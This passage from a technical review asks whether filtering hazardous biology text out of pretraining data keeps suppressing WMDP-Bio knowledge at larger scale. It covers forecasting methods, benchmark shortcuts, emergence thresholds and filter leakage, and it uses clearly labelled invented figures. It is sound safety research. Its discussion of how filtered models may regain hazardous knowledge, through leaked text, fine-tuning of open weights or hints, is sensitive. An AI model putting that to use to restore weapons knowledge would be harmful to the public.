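E₁ and E₂ are the lowest values the two losses can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the model size or optimizer settings left the curve almost unchanged. Even the curve for Mamba, an architecture quite unlike the transformer, nearly matched Llama's when both models were trained on the same data.

Changing the training data greatly shifted the curve relating loss on general text to loss on a task. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared two 417-million-parameter Llama models, one trained on FineWeb-Edu and the other on C4, a broader collection of web pages. Both had an average loss of 3.58 nats over five sets of general text. If they had shared a curve, their losses on the correct answers to MMLU questions would also have been equal, but the FineWeb-Edu model had a loss of 2.24 and the C4 model 5.33.

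A hazard filter changes far less of the corpus than a switch from C4 to FineWeb-Edu. In the study's nearest case, removing duplicates from The Pile, a large mixed corpus, shifted the curve only slightly. But removing duplicates affects every subject a little, while a hazard filter takes most of its text from the one subject that the questions cover, so its effect on those questions could be much larger than the share of text removed suggests. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter, for instance, raised loss far more on the answers to medical exams than on medical articles. It is unknown whether an unfiltered model with the same article loss would do as badly on the answers.

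In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues use the name "perplexity-capability correspondence" for the finding that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities when they have equal perplexity (the exponential of the loss). They take the idea, including the fixed-data condition, from Mayilvahanan and colleagues. When they checked it on two versions of the transformer, accuracy on several easy benchmarks followed a single trend against pretraining loss. They write that changing the data breaks the correspondence, and they recommend their method only for research that changes the model. A paired filter study changes the data and keeps the model, so both papers count against assuming that the filtered and unfiltered families share a curve.

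A study can avoid this problem by measuring task loss directly on the hazard questions in both families. It must still convert task loss to accuracy, and there is much less evidence on that step. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not study it. Meta's researchers fit a single S-curve to two generations of Llama models with different training data, so the conversion may hold despite some differences in training data. However, neither generation's data had been filtered to remove the subject being tested.

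Filtering could move the S-curve in either direction. Suppose an unfiltered model has a loss of 2.0 nats on the correct answer and 2.5 on the best wrong one. If a filter makes the subject's whole vocabulary unfamiliar, both losses might rise by 0.8. The invented curve associates the new task loss of 2.8 with a score near chance, yet the model still ranks the correct answer first, so a shared curve exaggerates the gap. If the filter instead removes the facts that separate right answers from wrong ones but leaves the vocabulary familiar, accuracy can collapse with little change in task loss, and a shared curve understates the gap. Token-level filters that stop a model from learning to predict specialist words seem more likely to make a shared curve exaggerate the gap.

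Shifting the filtered family's midpoint by just 0.2 nats would change the gap at 10^26 FLOP by 17 points, from 36 at a midpoint of 2.2 to 19 at 2.4 or 53 at 2.0. The rungs can't be used to choose between these midpoints. The invented filtered model scores 25.6% at 4 × 10^20 FLOP, so the whole filtered family is still on the flat part of its curve, and a forecaster has to take the rest of the curve from the unfiltered family.

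### WMDP as a hazard benchmark

The most widely used hazard benchmark in this research is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, released in March 2024. Experts wrote its four-option multiple-choice questions to test knowledge that is close to what a weapon-maker would need but harmless in itself. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions on six topics, including dual-use virology, viral vectors and the history of bioterrorism. WMDP's developers say the datasets and questions together cost more than $200,000 to make.

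WMDP tests factual recall, so a projection of WMDP accuracy covers only part of the risk. The benchmark does not measure whether a high-scoring model could guide someone through laboratory work, or whether a low-scoring one could still help a person who supplied the missing facts in the prompt.

Two filtering studies have used it on models trained from scratch. The larger, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Each run took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual approximation, roughly seven times as much as the largest model of Roland and colleagues. The researchers kept training the unfiltered model until it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, so that a filter would have something to remove.

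The strong filter discards every document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The weak filter works the same way in that stage. In a final stage of 50 billion tokens, which includes more scientific text, the weak filter discards a document with at least two listed terms only if a classifier also flags it. The filtered models trained on slightly more than one pass through their data to match the unfiltered model's token count.

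### Questions that a model can answer without reading them

O'Brien and colleagues found that WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They also gave three capable models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three picked the correct option for the same 405 questions, so O'Brien and colleagues excluded these as prone to shortcuts and kept the other 868 as a stricter test. In another version, the model scores each answer separately, without seeing the list of options, on 1,076 questions suited to that format.

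| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut-prone questions | 868 stricter questions | Answers scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The strong filter lowers accuracy by 13 points on the full test, 24 on the shortcut-prone questions and 8.5 on the stricter subset. The drop is largest on the shortcut-prone questions, but it should have been smallest there if shortcuts required no knowledge of biology. Some of these questions are probably easy for a reader who knows the field. In one of the published examples, the correct option is the only accurate description of what a viral enzyme does, so someone who knows a little virology could pick it without seeing the question. The stricter subset therefore leaves out some questions that test real knowledge.

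Shortcuts also make it unclear where the S-curve begins. A model that knows no biology scores 25% if it guesses at random and 46% if it has learned to prefer long answers. Both filtered models score about 40% on the full test, which could reflect remaining knowledge, a partly learned preference for long answers, or both. When it scores each answer separately, the strongly filtered model performs at chance. Forecasters who take 25% as the floor for the full test could mistake better test-taking for greater knowledge of biology.

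O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions in training. They trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models further on nearly 99,000 documents of such questions, after removing any that their term list flagged. Both models gained about 2 points on the stricter subset, so the gap between them barely changed.

The match between the filter and the test is a more serious limitation. O'Brien and colleagues built their term list from papers that WMDP's developers had collected, including the papers behind the questions. The filter therefore targets almost exactly what the test measures, and its effect on hazardous knowledge outside those papers may be smaller.

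### Anthropic's result and the share of knowledge removed

In the other study, Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool to keep the number of documents equal. At the model size they call medium, filtering reduced WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not decline significantly.

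They describe this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one scored 5.8. By the same measure, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 47% of the score above chance on the stricter questions, but all of it when the model scored each answer separately. Test format therefore matters more here than the difference between the two studies.

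The percentage of the above-chance score that filtering removes can change with scale, even for the same filter. In the invented pair, filtering removes 97% of the score above chance at 4 × 10^20 FLOP, 48% at 10^26 and 18% at 10^28, even though the slowdown grows throughout. A 33% reduction at a medium size therefore doesn't justify expecting 33% at frontier compute.

A filter's accuracy on labelled examples is also a poor substitute for training filtered and unfiltered models and measuring the gap. Chen, Tucker and colleagues tested candidate classifiers on synthetic documents, and the most accurate was a large model prompted with a description of harmful content. When they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller, fine-tuned classifier had flagged, the resulting model did slightly better on WMDP than the unfiltered one. They suggest that real pretraining documents differ too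 much from the synthetic ones for the classifier's accuracy to carry over.

### Why one size gives no slope

Each study reports a gap at a single model size, which is compatible with any trend. In the invented pair, the gap is 36 points both at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, where it is growing quickly, and at 10^26 FLOP, where it is shrinking. Knowing both models' scores makes the trend a little easier to predict. An unfiltered model at 43% has plenty of room to improve, so the next increase in size will probably widen the gap unless the filtered model's score also starts to rise. How soon it rises depends on the filtered model's own loss curve, which takes several model sizes to estimate.

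The two studies found a gap of 3 points for a weaker model and 13 for a stronger one, but these results cannot reliably be treated as two points on one line. The studies used different filters, different training data and different sets of WMDP questions, and any of these could account for the whole difference. Anthropic also did not publish its model's size.

The models from *Deep Ignorance* could give a compute ratio like the one Roland and colleagues use, as well as a gap in scores. O'Brien and colleagues released intermediate checkpoints for most of the models, so someone could find the point in the unfiltered run at which the WMDP score equalled the filtered model's final score. That ratio would cover only one model size, and *Deep Ignorance* lists scaling trends for filtering as future work. Training a second pair with about 1 billion parameters would take much less compute than the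 first, but the smaller models might score at chance in the multiple-choice format, so task loss would be the more useful measurement.

### The record of benchmark forecasts

Such forecasts have a mixed record even for ordinary models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, and found that performance followed a straight line against a simple transformation of pretraining loss for 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or did not respond to scale.

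The 39% figure somewhat understates the two-step method's reliability. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted sudden S-shaped improvement as a failure because it is hard to extrapolate, but the two-step method expects an S-curve. They also used loss on general text, which predicts accuracy on some tasks less well than task loss does. The figure also doesn't imply that only 15% of gaps (39% of 39%) are predictable, because a task that is noisy for one model family is likely to be noisy for the other.

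Their comparisons of training corpora are more troubling for filter studies. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on one corpus seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but later when they measured it on computer code. A paired filter study also compares two training corpora, so its projected accuracy gap could depend on which text is used to measure loss. Small changes in set-up mattered too. Of the ten tasks shared by two earlier studies, three showed clearly different trends. Performance on CommonsenseQA, for example, improved steadily in one study but rose and fell in the other, which had used fewer answer options per question.

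In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain that task loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and each of three wrong options 0.2, it answers correctly. If the correct option stays at 0.4 but one wrong option has 0.45, the model answers incorrectly, although its loss is the same. To forecast accuracy, a researcher therefore has to predict how probability moves among particular wrong answers as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues think scaling laws for those wrong answers may be possible.

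This is a larger problem when predicting a gap than when predicting a single score. The wrong options on a hazard benchmark use the same specialist vocabulary as the right ones, so the filter changes the probabilities of all four options. A rule that predicts the probabilities of wrong answers in the unfiltered family may therefore fail in the filtered one. Measuring the losses of all four options in both families would show, at least for the small models, whether those losses move together.

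But adding the wrong answers to the forecast does not always improve it. Bhagia and colleagues tried a version of task loss that includes them. It tracked accuracy more closely in the second step, and the average error in the first step was about the same as before, but the final errors on MMLU rose from under 1 point to about 9 and 10 points. The new measure varied very little between weak and strong models, so a small error in predicting it became a large error in the score. On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, it fell only from 0.69 to 0.65 nats as accuracy rose from random guessing to 83%.

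### Claimed successes and what they assume

Other researchers report much better results. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed about 100 public models without training any. It found that a few underlying abilities accounted for most of the variation in standard benchmark scores, and that these abilities rose steadily with the logarithm of compute within each model family. When plotted against these abilities, several skills that had seemed to appear suddenly followed smooth S-curves, which could be predicted from models weaker than Llama 2 7B. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea and reports accurate predictions for 12 benchmarks across many model families.

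Both methods assume that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into shared abilities. A hazard filter is designed to remove one subject and leave general ability intact, which would violate that assumption. If the filtered and unfiltered models have the same scores on standard benchmarks, a forecast based only on those scores gives them the same WMDP accuracy, and so a gap of zero. Either method could predict the effect of filtering only if it included an additional ability specific to the forget domain, and the public models in these studies were not chosen to reveal one.

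Forecasts from general loss have the same weakness. In tests by Bhagia and colleagues, loss on general web text predicted ARC-Challenge scores much better than task loss did, with errors of 0.9 and 2.5 points instead of 10.4 and 11.1. But a good filter barely changes loss on general text, so a forecast based on it would also show almost no gap between filtered and unfiltered models.

Better proxies may help. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates the ARC-Challenge accuracy of the open model OLMo-3-7B from earlier in its training. The typical error was 13 points for a curve based on loss, 7 for an S-curve, and 2 for a curve based on an alternative metric. The forecast covers a single training run, so it does not show that the metric would work across model sizes or for a filtered twin.

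The successful forecasts also extrapolated across smaller increases in compute. The largest model Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated from used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and their two main targets used roughly 80 and 200 times as much. Errors were larger for a 32-billion-parameter target that used nearly 600 times as much. When they cut the small models' total compute to 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter target's, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Rathi and Radford's whole unfiltered series used less than 0.001% of 10^26 FLOP.

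### Subtracting forecasts and matching scores

If the forecasts for the two models each have a typical error of 4 points, the average for Bhagia and colleagues, and the errors are independent, the projected gap has a typical error of nearly 6 points. That is twice the gap that Anthropic measured and about two-thirds of the one in *Deep Ignorance* on the stricter questions. If the errors are the same for both models, they cancel. They nearly did on ARC-Challenge, where the forecasts for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models were too low by 10.4 and 11.1 points, so the forecast difference between the models was wrong by only 0.7 points.

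The errors matched because those two models trained on the same data and had similar scores. But a filtered and an unfiltered model can be on very different parts of the S-curve. If the true midpoint of the invented curve were 2.1 nats instead of 2.2, the unfiltered model's score at 10^26 FLOP would fall by 0.3 points and the filtered model's by 9, so subtracting one forecast from the other would remove almost none of the error.

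A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by matching scores instead of subtracting them. Ruan and colleagues express a model's ability as the compute that a reference family would need to equal it. For a filter, the forecaster finds the unfiltered model with the same hazard-benchmark accuracy as the filtered one, then divides the filtered model's compute by the unfiltered model's to get a slowdown based on accuracy. This method does not require the two families to share a loss-to-accuracy curve. The ceiling also affects it much less, because it compares the filtered model with a weaker unfiltered model instead of the nearly perfect one trained with the same compute. In the invented pair at 10^26 FLOP, the filtered model's 63.7% accuracy matches that of an unfiltered model trained with 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a slowdown of 39,000.

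Matching models by accuracy fails when scores are near chance, which is where small studies have most of their data. At 4 × 10^20 FLOP, the hypothetical filtered model scores 25.6%. Sampling error alone is about 1.5 points on a test of 868 questions, so this score is consistent with any unfiltered model trained with less than about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A researcher could conclude only that the slowdown is at least about 10, when it is actually 79. Task loss would still distinguish the models at that size, so small training runs are better suited to measuring loss, and accuracy becomes informative only once the filtered model scores measurably above chance.

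## Abilities that appear only above a threshold

Some abilities seem to be missing from small models and then appear within a fairly narrow range of scale. If a hazardous ability behaves like this, comparing small filtered and unfiltered models can't show the filter's effect on it, because neither kind has the ability yet. A forecaster then has to estimate how much compute each kind will need to acquire it.

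### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On MMLU, for example, several model families did no better than guessing up to about 10^22 FLOP but clearly beat chance at 3 to 5 × 10^23. Some abilities appeared only at higher compute. GPT-3 scored at chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM, a later Google model trained with about eight times as much compute, beat chance without the redesign they had suggested.

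Wei and colleagues also noticed that small models' loss on the correct answers could improve while their accuracy stayed near chance. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this into a general objection. Suppose a task requires *n* correct tokens in a row and the model's loss on each is L. Treating the tokens as independent, the chance of full marks is

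(e^(−L))^n = e^(−nL)

For a ten-token answer, lowering the loss per token, L, from 0.5 to 0.1 nats raises the probability of each correct token from 61% to 90%, but raises the chance of getting the whole answer right from 0.7% to 37%. A smooth fall in loss then looks like a sudden new ability. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures, exact string match and multiple-choice grade.

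Small test sets add to the effect because they cannot reliably detect small improvements. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance. The same fix is hard to apply to a hazard benchmark. Distinguishing a true score of 26% from the 25% expected from guessing takes about 7,500 questions at two standard errors, and the stricter subset of WMDP-Bio has 868.

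Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found thresholds that remained when they changed the metric. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same corpus and plotted scores on 12 datasets against pretraining loss. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam set, and school maths problems in English and in Chinese), all three models stayed near chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

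On the two exam sets, Du and colleagues still found the threshold when they measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all four options. It improved (fell) before the threshold, but not below 0.75, the score of a model that gives every option 25%. The early improvement therefore showed only that the models had become less confident in wrong answers.

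### Random seeds and training data

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why both sides found supporting evidence. The researchers trained hundreds of small models on an addition task, changing only the random seed among models of the same size. Near the threshold, some runs learned the skill and others did not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure based on loss.

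Zhao and colleagues found the same split on MMLU. They reset the final layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and retrained it 80 times on each of several mixtures of news text and exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most runs scored near zero because the models gave no valid answer. With 10%, some runs still scored near zero while others reached 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored around chance or better. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did so consistently at 10%.

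In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of ten differently seeded copies of each of five Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller copies never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. The skill appeared when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to, and transplanting those attention patterns into the previous checkpoint recovered most of the skill. This is good evidence of an abrupt internal change, but copying a sequence is very different from knowing facts about a virus.

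A result on factual knowledge is closer to the filtering problem. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes experiments in which Gu and colleagues mixed synthetic biographies into web text. Models abruptly began to memorise the biographies once the model was large enough or the biographies made up enough of the mixture, and the jumps were visible in validation loss. The survey also reports that Sun and Wang analysed thousands of public models and found no sharp jump on any of 12 benchmarks. The two findings are compatible, because averaging over models with different thresholds produces a gradual curve.

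On balance, some individual models acquire some skills suddenly, but the amount of compute they need to do so varies with the seed and the training data. Lourie and colleagues likewise conclude in *Small-Scale Experiments* that a better metric can reduce irregular scaling but not eliminate it.

### When each family crosses the threshold

Suppose an ability appears once a model's forget-domain loss falls to 2.19 nats. (The similarity to the threshold of Du and colleagues is a coincidence.) Write η for the required loss. The invented families reach it at

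unfiltered compute = 10^18 × (3.5/η)^(1/0.06)

filtered compute = 10^18 × (3.8/η)^(1/0.03)

The table gives these two crossings for several values of η. The last column assumes the largest rung is at 4 × 10^20 FLOP, as in Rathi and Radford's study.

| Loss needed (nats) | Unfiltered crossing (FLOP) | Filtered crossing (FLOP) | Delay factor | Crossings within the rungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 4.5 × 10^18 | 3.1 × 10^20 | 69 | Both |
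| 2.6 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2,200 | Unfiltered only |
| 2.19 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 10^26 | 39,000 | Neither |
| 2.0 | 1.1 × 10^22 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 170,000 | Neither |

For the ability that needs 2.19 nats, the filtered and unfiltered models both score at chance on every rung, so the gap is zero even though the slowdown has reached 79. Between 2.5 × 10^21 and 10^26 FLOP, only the unfiltered models have the ability, and the filter appears to work perfectly. Above 10^26 FLOP, the filtered models start to acquire it, and the gap shrinks once the unfiltered models have little left to gain.

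A perfect-looking gap is therefore weak evidence of how close the filtered family is to crossing the threshold itself. Rathi and Radford's filtered models, which scored around chance on medical exams while the unfiltered models did better, could be anywhere in this middle range. The mutation tests on protein models fit the same pattern at the small end, since filtering clearly reduced scores only in models with at least 650 million parameters.

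The delay factor equals the compute slowdown at the filtered crossing, which can be far larger than any slowdown measured on the rungs. A developer who multiplied the unfiltered crossing, 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, by the slowdown of 79 at the largest rung would expect the filtered family to cross at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. That estimate is about 500 times too low, because the delay factor is 39,000. Frontier compute would still make up that delay in about six and a half years if it keeps growing fivefold a year.

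Only a filtered family whose loss levels off above the threshold will never acquire the ability. With a floor E, a family whose loss follows E + A × C^(−α) crosses at

C = (A / (η − E))^(1/α)

which has a solution only if η is greater than E. Du and colleagues derive the same condition for model size. The loss curves considered earlier, which the rungs could not tell apart, give very different answers here. The filtered family crosses at 10^26 FLOP if it has no floor and at about 10^32 if its floor is 2 nats. A floor of 2.2 nats would mean that it never crosses, yet that curve stays within about 0.03 nats of the original on every rung. And if the filtered exponent doubles at 10^22 FLOP, the crossing comes at 10^24.

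### Whether both families have the same threshold

This arithmetic assumes that both families need the same loss, which may be wrong because they trained on different data. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) compared two series of OpenLLaMA models that differ only in their training corpus. On MMLU and a test of common sense, the second series rose above chance at a higher loss than the first, measured on the same set of web text. Lowering the hypothetical filtered family's required loss by only 0.1 nats, from 2.19 to 2.09, would move its crossing from 10^26 to nearly 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

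Two models with almost the same loss can differ in whether they cross the threshold. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B further, once on Basque alone and once on Basque with 20% English. The two versions had almost the same loss on Basque text, but the mixed version's score jumped by eight points early in training, while the Basque-only version's score never rose sharply, apparently because that version had lost the ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

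The cause of the threshold also matters. In the MMLU experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the runs that scored near zero had not learned the answer format, which a hazard filter leaves in the data. If the format is the obstacle, the filtered and unfiltered families should cross the threshold at about the same compute, and a gap in knowledge could then appear immediately. If the obstacle is missing knowledge, the filtered family should need more compute to cross it. Retain-domain questions in the same format would help separate the two cases, since a model that also scores at chance on those may not have learned the format.

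Near a threshold, one pair of models per rung isn't enough to measure the gap. Suppose 60% of unfiltered runs and 20% of filtered runs at some size acquire an ability. A single pair would show no gap 44% of the time, and 8% of the time only the filtered model would have the ability. Training several pairs with different seeds would let researchers estimate the difference in success rates, which is a better quantity to project.

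### Task loss below the threshold

Task loss shows differences between models that score at chance. Measuring it requires no extra training or help for the model, so it doesn't give a filtered model back the knowledge that the filter removed. However, unfamiliar vocabulary can inflate the loss.

According to Berti and colleagues, Elhady and colleagues came closer to measuring the ability to choose by comparing the loss on correct and incorrect answers. By this account, the Basque-only model immediately began to lose its ability to distinguish them, well before its accuracy fell behind. The same comparison might reveal a filter's effect while the filtered and unfiltered models both still score at chance.

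Neither measure predicts when a model will cross the threshold. Wei and colleagues note that they could not predict the scale at which accuracy would rise from their loss curves. Loss can also be a poor guide to which of two weak models is better. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven models with near-zero accuracy by their loss on worked solutions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, the ranking scored 0.33 for competition maths problems and −0.05 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields.

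### Bringing the threshold forward by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on a task rises above chance at a higher pretraining loss than one that only sees a few examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning data moves the threshold further. They use this to predict a crossing from models that have not reached it:

1. Take checkpoints of a small model from different points in its training.
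2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on different amounts of task data.
3. Fit a line that is flat at first and then rises as loss falls, and let the bend depend on the number of fine-tuning examples *D*.
4. Extend the fitted bend back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

The bend follows E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c, where k, α and c are fitted constants. Snell and colleagues used only checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the threshold, and checked their predictions with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predictions were accurate to within 0.1 nats on all four benchmarks they tried. The method worked from models with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model on MMLU and 3.9 times less on school maths, but only 1.9 and 2.3 times less on the other two benchmarks.

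That is a short extrapolation for a filter study. If the largest rung is 4 × 10^20 FLOP, the invented crossings are at about 6 times that compute for the unfiltered model and 250,000 times for the filtered one. An error of 0.1 nats, which counted as a success, would also change the compute at the filtered crossing by a factor of four or five.

The comparison between the two OpenLLaMA series is more encouraging, because the method correctly predicted from the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints alone that the second series would cross the threshold first on MMLU. A paired filter study also compares two corpora using one architecture, so researchers could fit a bend for each family against loss on shared general text. But removing the tested subject changes the training data much more than choosing different web pages does.

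Fine-tuning on hazard questions would teach the filtered model some of the missing facts, whereas the unfiltered model may already have those facts and need only practice in using them. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there. Extending the curve back to a few examples is supposed to remove the effect of the extra training, but that effect would be much larger for the filtered family.

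Fine-tuning both models on retain-domain questions in the same format can reduce this problem. O'Brien and colleagues did similar extra training on harmless multiple-choice questions, and it barely changed the gap. Such training would reveal knowledge hidden by an unfamiliar format, but it might not change a threshold caused by missing facts.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, so it is also worth projecting the compute at which a family of filtered models acquires the ability after a fixed amount of fine-tuning on hazardous data.

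### Graded hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues use hints to make the questions easier by a controlled amount, instead of training the model on the task. They test three kinds. One shows the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. The third, called logit mixing, adds a stronger model's scores for each possible next token to those of the model being tested. A hint level H sets the amount of help, and H = 0 is the original benchmark.

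Accuracy rose smoothly with both help and compute, so they fitted a single curve to all the results:

accuracy = max(F, l + (u − l) × logistic(β₁ × log₁₀ C + β₂ × H + β₃))

F is the score of models that cannot yet do the task, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve, and the three β values are fitted constants. One unit of help has the same effect as increasing compute by β₂/β₁ powers of ten. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for a larger model without hints.

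Van Adrichem and colleagues ran their main test on Delphi, an openly released series of models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the models scored near zero without hints until training compute reached 10^22 FLOP. When shown half the words of a solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOP scored above 7%. They then used logit mixing, with only the models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP, to forecast the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. A standard fit to the same models missed by 13 points, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12.

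This forecast extends three orders of magnitude from models that could barely do the task, much further than fine-tuning achieved. But Rathi and Radford's largest model is still 5.4 orders of magnitude below 10^26 FLOP. The forecast's accuracy also depended on repeated runs. With three seeds for every budget below 10^23 FLOP, the average error over nine versions of the fit was 3.3 points; with one seed it was 10.2, more than the gap on the stricter WMDP-Bio questions in *Deep Ignorance*.

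Hints raise a more serious fairness problem than fine-tuning does. Half of a worked maths solution still leaves the model some arithmetic to do, but half of an explanation about a virus may contain the fact that the filter removed. A larger filtered model would probably make better use of such a hint because it reads better. This would appear in the fitted curve as a benefit of compute, even at H = 0, where there is no hint. The curve could then overestimate the filtered family's unaided score and underestimate the gap.

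Logit mixing goes further, because the stronger model supplies knowledge with every token. At a high enough hint level, the stronger model determines the answer and every tested model reaches the same accuracy, so the method itself removes the gap. Van Adrichem and colleagues also found that accuracy improved at moderate to high levels when they ignored the tested model's scores. A filtered model with vague predictions about virology might therefore do better with this help than an unfiltered model with confident, mistaken ones.

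Hints drawn only from the retain domain would be fairer. For a virology question, they could explain the general cell biology and leave out anything specific to the virus. Researchers would still need to check that these hints raise scores smoothly in both families, which is less likely if the questions depend on isolated facts. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test hints on safety evaluations. A medical pair would be a sensible first trial, because researchers could train both families until they beat chance without hints, then compare the forecast crossings with the real ones.

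## What could make the gap close at larger scale

In most of the paired studies, the gap widened with model size. It could level off or close in models larger than those tested if bigger filtered models learn forget-domain knowledge from text the filter missed, work it out from subjects the filter allowed, or receive it after pretraining. Unfiltered models could also improve more slowly once a frontier run has used up the supply of new text.

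### Leaked text grows with the corpus

A filter's recall is the share of forget-domain text that it catches. Suppose that 1% of a corpus belongs to the forget domain and that the filter's recall is 95%. In 36 billion tokens, the compute-optimal amount for Rathi and Radford's largest model, the filter misses 18 million of the 360 million forget tokens. In 30 trillion tokens, it misses 15 billion, about 42 times as many as the smaller corpus contained before filtering. To miss only 18 million tokens in the larger corpus, the filter would need a recall of 99.994%.

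These numbers are less bad for the filter than they look, because the gap compares the large filtered model with a large unfiltered one that has trained on 300 billion forget tokens. Between the 61-million and 1.8-billion-parameter models, the training text also grows from 1.2 billion to 36 billion tokens, so leakage grows thirtyfold if the filter's recall stays constant, and the slowdown still rose over that range. A curve fitted to the small models therefore already includes the effect of leakage that grows in step with the corpus, but extending it assumes that the next 830-fold increase will have the same kind of effect as the first thirtyfold one.

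That assumption has to fail at some point if the missed documents are a random sample of the forget domain. Let f be the share that leaks. A filtered model with N parameters and D training tokens has seen as much forget-domain text as an unfiltered model with f × N parameters and f × D tokens. The filtered model is larger and has read more about everything else, so it should do at least as well on the forget domain. The smaller model needs only f² times the compute, which puts a limit on the slowdown:

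S ≤ 1/f²

The table applies this limit to the invented pair of families, whose slowdown rises tenfold for every hundredfold increase in compute.

| Recall | Leaked tokens, 36-billion-token run | Leaked tokens, 30-trillion-token run | Limit on the slowdown | Compute at which the invented pair reaches the limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18 million | 15 billion | 400 | 10^22 |
| 99% | 3.6 million | 3 billion | 10,000 | 6 × 10^24 |
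| 99.9% | 0.36 million | 300 million | 1 million | 6 × 10^28 |

With 95% recall, the slowdown stops growing at about 25 times the compute of the largest rung. The earlier curve whose filtered exponent doubles at 10^22 FLOP behaves this way, so the slowdown from a leaky filter could show a convincing upward trend in small models and still be a hundred times smaller than projected at 10^26 FLOP. A real curve would probably start bending sooner and bend gradually. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a slowdown of 400 equals a little under four years of growth.

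The limit is too low when models learn less from the missed text than from average text. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier has an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.894 on web text. If about a tenth of medical tokens got through, the limit would be a 100-fold slowdown, but the stricter token filter caused a slowdown of at least 890-fold. Either fewer than 3.4% of medical tokens got through, or the models learned less from the missed tokens than they would have from a random sample. The second explanation seems more likely, since many of the missed tokens were presumably borderline words surrounded by placeholders, whereas a document filter's mistake lets through a whole passage.

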